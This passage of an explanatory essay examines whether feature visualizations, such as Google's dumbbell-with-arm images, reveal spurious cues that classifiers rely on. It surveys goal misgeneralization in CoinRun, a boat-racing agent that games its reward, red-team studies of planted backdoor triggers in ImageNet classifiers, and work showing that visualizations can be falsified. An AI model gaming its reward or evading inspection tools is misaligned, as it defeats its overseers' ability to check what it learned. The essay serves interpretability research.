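on average, where $\tau$ is the path that the agent takes. The left side is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some reward, and the right side is its probability if the agent is an unoptimized device. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness for an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. A classifier produces a set of scores for each photograph and takes no path, so there is nothing to put into this formula. The dumbbells could be a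 case of concept misgeneralization, but they aren't a case of goal misgeneralization.

Even for agents, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found examples only in demonstrations, not in deployed systems. It adds that the behaviour in these examples is consistent with a wrong goal but does not show that the system has learned one internally.

### The highest score and the typical case

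Mentions of the dumbbells in writing on AI alignment are hard to find. A LessWrong summary of Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* lists some of its early examples, including a neural network that treated asthma as reducing the risk of pneumonia. The dumbbells aren't on that list, but the book may still mention them. One connection to alignment is Olah, who co-wrote Google's post. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an "auditing game" in which one researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another researcher then has to find the change without looking at the errors.

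Alignment writers have argued more about the method behind the pictures. Slate Star Codex's *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* (2016) drew an optimistic lesson from it. A classifier that detects pornography can also help generate the most pornographic possible images, which the essay took as a sign that the classifier understands the category abstractly. The essay, which calls itself uninformed speculation, suggested that an AI might learn morality from examples in a similar way. Google had used the same general kind of image as evidence that a network's concept was faulty. Both interpretations could be right, since a network can learn most of a category and still get part of it wrong.

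A more pessimistic argument on alignment forums concerns how an AI system might use a learned concept. If the system has a learned score for "good outcome" and picks the plan with the highest score, that plan could be bizarre even if the score works well on ordinary cases. The most probable essay is likewise of little use to someone who wants an excellent one. On this view, looking at what maximizes the dumbbell score is the right test, and the arm is a mild example of what can go wrong.

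The reply is that sampling typical cases is a different operation from maximizing a score. A face generator trained on photographs produces samples from the range of faces it has learned, and even its most typical output looks like an ordinary face. Bayes' rule shows the difference:

$$\ln p(x \mid c) = \ln p(c \mid x) + \ln p(x) - \ln p(c)$$

Sampling dumbbell pictures means drawing an image $x$ with probability $p(x \mid c)$, where $c$ is the dumbbell category. This probability depends on both how common the image is, $p(x)$, and how strongly it indicates a dumbbell, $p(c \mid x)$. Class visualization increases a score related to $p(c \mid x)$ and uses only a rough natural-image prior to account for $p(x)$.

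Suppose the two-cue classifier had learned from data in which arms appeared in only 20 percent of dumbbell photographs and 10 percent of the others. A visible arm would still add $\ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69$ to the log-odds, so the highest-scoring image would always have an arm, even though 80 percent of the dumbbell photographs had none. The arms in all four pictures are therefore very weak evidence for Google's guess that the network had never been shown a bare dumbbell.

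The wider worry remains despite this reply, because a system that searches for the best plan really does maximize. Keeping it close to typical plans would help, but could also rule out good plans that are unusual. The maximizing standard is too strict, though, for judging whether the network had the wrong concept of a dumbbell. Without a natural-image prior, the search tended to produce something like television static whatever the category, so the same standard would imply that the network had the wrong concept of a banana too.

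### The tank detector

In an older story that makes much the same point about training data, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did perfectly on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance on new ones. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

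In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected versions of the tank story and concluded that it probably never happened. The versions differ on the decade, the kind of photograph and whether the tanks were photographed in sunny or cloudy weather, and none leads to a primary source. The likely origin is a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist in the audience, suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Fredkin recalled this in a 2013 email and didn't claim that anyone had confirmed his suggestion.

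Branwen thinks the talk was probably about work by Kanal and Randall. Their 1964 system first reduced photographs to something like outlines, which removes overall brightness, so it may not have been able to make the mistake. The Army then classified the project's final reports, and no published rebuttal stopped the story from spreading.

The dumbbells are much better documented than the tanks, because their makers published the pictures and described the method. But the explanation for the arms is about as well established as Fredkin's suggestion. In both cases, an informed person made a plausible guess about the training photographs, and other people repeated it as a finding. This may have taken decades with the tanks, while Popular Science did it with the dumbbells in a single article.

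Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, later actually built the faulty tank detector. They trained an image classifier on tanks in bright light and forests in dim light. It separated the training photographs perfectly but did badly on photographs with less of that bias. Their software also produced a second classifier that fitted the original labels, and picked out the new images on which the two disagreed most. The two most extreme images were enough for a person to see which classifier relied on brightness. They were promoting their company's technology and give no error rates, and they chose the photographs to cause the fault, so the experiment shows only that such a fault can happen. The approach would still suit the dumbbells, because a bare dumbbell fits the concept "dumbbell" but not "dumbbell with an arm", and a person could settle that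 case with one label.

A classifier trained in the usual way doesn't necessarily learn an object's surroundings as part of the object. Branwen cites a demonstration by Henderson and Rothe in which covering the sky in a tank photograph didn't affect a standard classifier, but covering the tank's treads did.

Branwen also objects that such stories draw attention to the wrong risk. Biased data tend to be a self-limiting problem, because the errors a system makes in use become counterexamples for its next version. A wrong objective, however, does more damage as the algorithm improves, and extra data doesn't fix it. One of Branwen's examples is a boat-racing program that earned points for hitting targets, and circled to keep hitting them instead of finishing the race.

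But errors only help correct the next version if someone notices them and supplies the right labels. One of Branwen's own examples shows how easily they can be missed. Thomas Dietterich's students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and the classifier learned the bubble patterns, which differed from day to day. Its results looked surprisingly good until a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the output, revealed the fault. Branwen also expected training on many varied categories to gradually remove such shortcuts, but Neuhaus and colleagues still found 322 spurious features in ImageNet.

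CoinRun is a harder case for the objection because its biased data produced the wrong objective. The reward was correct, but the coin never moved, so the agent learned to pursue something else. Branwen is right that better data can repair this, whereas it can't repair a reward for the wrong thing. But the data has to vary in the right way. The CoinRun levels already varied in layout and obstacles, and the agent ignored the coin until the coin's position varied too.

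## Whether such pictures can reveal what a network relies on

More varied training data can repair a shortcut like the one in CoinRun, but only once someone knows what to vary. The coin's fixed position was easy to spot, but with a thousand categories of photographs, nobody knows beforehand which accompanying details a network has picked up. Mordvintsev and colleagues proposed visualization as a way to find out, writing that it can "help us correct these kinds of training mishaps". In their own example, they suspected a problem with the training photographs but did not correct it.

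### Why build a picture instead of looking at photographs

A simpler way to find out what a network responds to is to run the training photographs through it and look at the ones that score highest. This would be nearly useless for finding out whether the network relies on arms, because if most dumbbell photographs include an arm, most of the high-scoring ones will too, whether or not the arm raises the score.

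Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* for building a picture instead, because optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". The search starts from noise and changes the picture only to raise the score, so if gym mirrors have no effect on the dumbbell score, the search does not favor adding one, however many mirrors the training photographs contain.

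"Causing" here means causing the score, so an arm that raises the dumbbell score should appear in the picture. The method could therefore, in principle, detect the kind of fault Google described, but it could not show how much the arm matters.

The argument also depends on the natural-image prior. A very weak prior leaves noise that hides much of what the network detects, while blurring discourages real edges along with the noise. Olah and colleagues warn that when a second, image-generating network serves as the prior, it may be unclear which content came from the classifier. Strong priors therefore bring back the misleading correlations that optimization was supposed to remove.

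In their survey of earlier work, Olah and colleagues credit Google's 2015 post with exploring "GMM priors for classes". A GMM, or Gaussian mixture model, is fitted to data, so this prior could have contained more information about photographs than a plain preference for smoothness. If Google fitted it to small patches of photographs, it could have supplied textures and edges but probably not a whole arm. Olah and colleagues don't describe the fitting or say whether the dumbbell pictures used this prior. The arms still most likely came from the classifier's weights, but that inference is a little less secure than it would be if Google were known to have used only blurring.

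### One category, several kinds of picture

A picture with a high score shows one way to get a high score. Olah and colleagues give an example from inside GoogLeNet, where a single optimized image contained eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images together, with an extra term in the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves. The unit seemed to respond mostly to fur texture, and real photographs broadly confirmed this: one that activated it showed a spoon with the texture and colour of dog fur. Anyone who had stopped at the first image would have got the unit wrong. (The extra term has its own drawback, which is that it can introduce unrelated content, including eyes.)

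Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied the same problem for whole categories. A grocery-store score has to be high both for rows of produce and for a shopfront seen from the car park. They call these different kinds of image facets, and they draw them out as follows:

1. Run all of a category's training photographs, about 1300, through the network and record the activity of a late layer.
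2. Arrange the photographs on a plane so that those with similar activity lie close together, and divide them into ten clusters.
3. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. Run gradient ascent from each average instead of from noise.

For bell peppers, this produced pictures of a single red pepper, several red peppers together, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For cinemas, it produced rows of seats and the outside of the building at night. An image built for one category can score higher for another. The network ranked "custard apple" first for one grocery-store picture and "fig" first for another.

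A dumbbell category could easily have one facet with a lifter and another with a pair of weights on a white background. Google's four pictures may all belong to the first. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Erhan and colleagues in which different random starts usually led to the same final image, so four pictures with arms may not be much better evidence than one. The pictures also don't show that bare dumbbells score low, just as a picture of a red pepper doesn't show that green peppers do.

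The facet method would be worth trying on a dumbbell classifier, starting from an average of photographs of bare dumbbells. If the result stayed bare and scored highly, the network wouldn't need an arm. If an arm appeared, that would be good evidence that arms raise the score even for this kind of image. Starting from an average of photographs with arms would show much less, because the arm would already be there.

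### Noodles and woks

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues used a visualization to find a cue that GoogLeNet might rely on, then tested that cue on photographs. GoogLeNet is the most likely source of the dumbbell pictures.

They ran a million training photographs through the network and recorded the activity at one random position in each. A program arranged these records on a plane, with similar ones close together, and divided the plane into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the records and generated an image to match the average. They also estimated how much each record contributed to each class score, using

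$$\text{contribution to } S_c \approx h \cdot \nabla_h S_c$$

where $h$ is the list of activities at that position and $\nabla_h S_c$ gives the slope of the class score with respect to each of them. The result is a map of what the network detects, with labels for the categories that each region supports.

On a map comparing "frying pan" with "wok", one of the images on the wok side looked like noodles. Carter and colleagues pasted a picture of noodles into a photograph of a frying pan to see how the classification changed. They then tested ten patches for each of several pairs of categories on 1000 training photographs of the original category. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two out of five photographs, or about half when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They also compared each patch with one of random noise, since a patch might work just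 by covering the original object. According to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, the noodles succeeded 45 percent of the time and some other patches up to 93 percent.

Some of those patches exploit a different fault. Adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale can make the network label the whale a great white shark, because one detector responds both to the ball's red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. This can happen even if no shark photograph contains a baseball. The noodles are more like the arm, since OpenAI describes them as correlated with the right answer but not a cause of it.

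The experiment shows that noodles count as evidence for a wok. It doesn't show that noodles alone would get the label, because a frying pan already looks a lot like a wok and may need only a little more evidence. It also doesn't show that the network fails to recognize an empty wok. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans, but they give no count, so their explanation is about as well supported as Google's, which was qualified with "maybe". They also say that many comparisons reveal no such patches, and that a different approach would probably find them more systematically.

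The atlas by Carter and colleagues includes a region of people, although very few ImageNet categories are for people. Images in that region support categories for things people use or wear, such as hammers, flutes and bow ties. This makes it more plausible that detectors for people also contribute to the dumbbell score, but Carter and colleagues don't discuss dumbbells.

### What people can predict from the pictures

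If visualizations isolate causes, people who have seen them should be able to predict how a unit responds when part of a photograph is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this on units in GoogLeNet's hidden layers in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different area. One square reduced the unit's activity as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

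Each of five groups had 50 participants recruited online. Four groups saw nine reference images for the unit, and the fifth saw none.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimized visualizations | 67–68% |
| Photographs that activate the unit strongly, alone, mixed with visualizations or partly blurred | 66–67% |

Visualizations helped a little, but ordinary photographs helped just as much. Always choosing the copy whose square hid less of the main object, without looking at any reference images, gave the right answer about 63 percent of the time. Two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants, so carelessness among the participants doesn't explain the result.

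This counts against the claim that optimized pictures help people understand causes better than photographs do. But a hidden unit may respond to something that has no name, whereas a class score has a label, so someone who knows that a picture is supposed to show a dumbbell can see at once that the arm is extra.

### Searching for planted cues

A network with a false association known to the experimenters but not to the viewers would better imitate Google's situation. For *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted twelve such associations in an ImageNet classifier by tampering with its training data. Four of the triggers were ordinary objects in the photographs. For example, they relabeled pictures containing a fork as "cicada" and pictures containing a doughnut as "spoonbill". Another four were small inserted patches, such as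 a smiley face, and the last four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin.

They then generated images for the affected categories with nine methods and asked 1000 people to identify the triggers, each from a list of eight options. A hundred people judged each method's images, and another hundred saw the images from all nine together. With the best methods, people did much better than the 12.5 percent expected from guessing, but no method reached 50 percent on average. Nobody could reliably identify the style triggers with any method. People did best when they saw all the methods' images together, though not by a statistically significant margin.

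Class visualization was among both the best and the worst methods that Casper and colleagues tested. When they described the image as a sum of waves, the approach Olah and colleagues had favored, they found no compelling evidence that the method worked. Visualizing the same class score was among the most successful methods when they used a small network to generate the image. The classifier and the planted cues were the same in both cases, so a viewer's chance of finding the fault depended heavily on how the experimenter constrained the picture.

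Casper and colleagues point out that real debugging may be harder, because planted associations tend to be strong and choosing from eight options is easier than naming a cue unaided. But a fork looks strange in a picture of a cicada, and a viewer might dismiss it as an artifact. An arm holding a dumbbell is easier to recognize.

### Cues that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether people notice a cue they haven't been warned about. They tested heatmaps of important pixels, a ranking of the training examples that most influenced an answer, and TCAV, which measures how much a user-chosen concept affects a category. They didn't test feature visualization.

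They built faulty classifiers by adding a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one category. A classifier counted as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85 percent of them into that category. In the user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely wouldn't recommend using it) to 5 (definitely would). Adebayo and colleagues told one group about possible spurious cues and left the other uninformed. These were the median ratings:

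| Explanation | Sound classifier, uninformed | Faulty classifier, uninformed | Faulty classifier, informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for uninformed users. Heatmaps and TCAV made those users warier of the faulty classifier, but their median response of 3 meant they were undecided. Only informed users with TCAV rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a common measure for comparing explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and according to its subtitle, some of them may be effective.

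A heatmap can point to a hospital tag only if the user happens to feed in an image that has one, and TCAV can test for the tag only if the user thinks of it first. Class visualization has neither limitation, but the viewer still has to notice that something doesn't belong, which is easy with arms on a dumbbell and much harder with a blurred background. The heatmaps in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments were also poor at revealing blur, even when the experimenters knew to look for it.

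### Whether networks process the pictures like photographs

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) raises a more basic doubt about whether a network processes such pictures the way it processes photographs. The researchers generated class visualizations for GoogLeNet, fed them back in, and compared the activity in each layer with the activity that real photographs produce. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same category and 0 means no more similar than photographs of different categories. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where the activity produced by a generated cat was about as similar to that produced by a photograph of a pizza as to that produced by a photograph of a cat. The similarity rose only in the last third.

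Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That seems too strong if the aim is only to find cues. A network's early layers can process a generated picture in an unusual way even when the picture contains something that matters in photographs, such as the noodles. But the result is a good reason not to assume that an arm in a generated picture affects the network in the same way as an arm in a photograph.

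They also prove a limit on what the highest-scoring image can reveal. Suppose someone knows which images give the highest and lowest values of a score $f$, and what those values are. Guessing the midpoint for every other image gives an error of at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

By the theorem, no other way of using this information guarantees a smaller maximum error. For any prediction rule and any network, there is another network with the same extremes for which the rule is off by at least that much on some image. Knowing that the network came from ordinary training doesn't remove the problem.

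The invented two-cue classifier shows why. It gives its highest score to a dumbbell with an arm and its lowest to a photograph with neither, whether arms appear in 80 percent or 99.9 percent of its dumbbell photographs. But it accepts a bare dumbbell at 80 percent and rejects it at 99.9 percent. The theorem concerns the worst case, and real networks may be more predictable, but it still rules out inferring a bare dumbbell's score from a picture of a dumbbell with an arm.

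Someone who controls the network can also falsify the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that visualizations showed unrelated images while behavior on photographs stayed much the same. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues did so too in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), which also offers a defence.

### What defenders can reply

Olah and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wrote that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and recommended combining it with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues call the method useful for exploring a network but advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis. The two positions are similar, and the noodle experiment fits both because it used photographs to confirm a cue that the visualization had suggested.

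Google claimed only that visualization *can help*, and visualization has played a part in at least one correction, the SpuFix method of Neuhaus and colleagues. But their work doesn't separate the effect of the generated images from that of the photographs and heatmaps the labelers also saw, which might have been enough on their own.

Newer methods make much clearer pictures. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust an image until the activity it produces in several layers has the same distribution as the activity from real reference photographs, instead of maximizing the score. They tested how recognizable the results were with CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. For one standard classifier, CLIP matched 67 percent of their pictures to the right category, compared with 7 percent for the approach that Olah and colleagues had favored and 69 percent for real photographs.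 In a study with 58 people, their pictures also got higher ratings and more accurate descriptions than those from older methods.

Without a correction, the clearer pictures could be worse than Google's murky ones for finding spurious cues. When the target is a category, the reference photographs are a random selection from that category. If most dumbbell photographs include an arm, matching their statistics will tend to put an arm in the picture even if the classifier ignores arms. Görgün and colleagues recognize this problem for units inside the network, where matching would encourage irrelevant backgrounds, and they reduce it by weighting each activity by its estimated relevance to the unit. They also tried the weighting on whole categories.

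The weighting revealed a possible case of the same fault. Some of the three units most relevant to "pineapple" seemed to detect groups of fruit. Görgün and colleagues call this a sign of overfitting, since many of the training photographs show pineapples among other fruit. A next step would be to test the network on photographs of a pineapple by itself and a fruit bowl without one.
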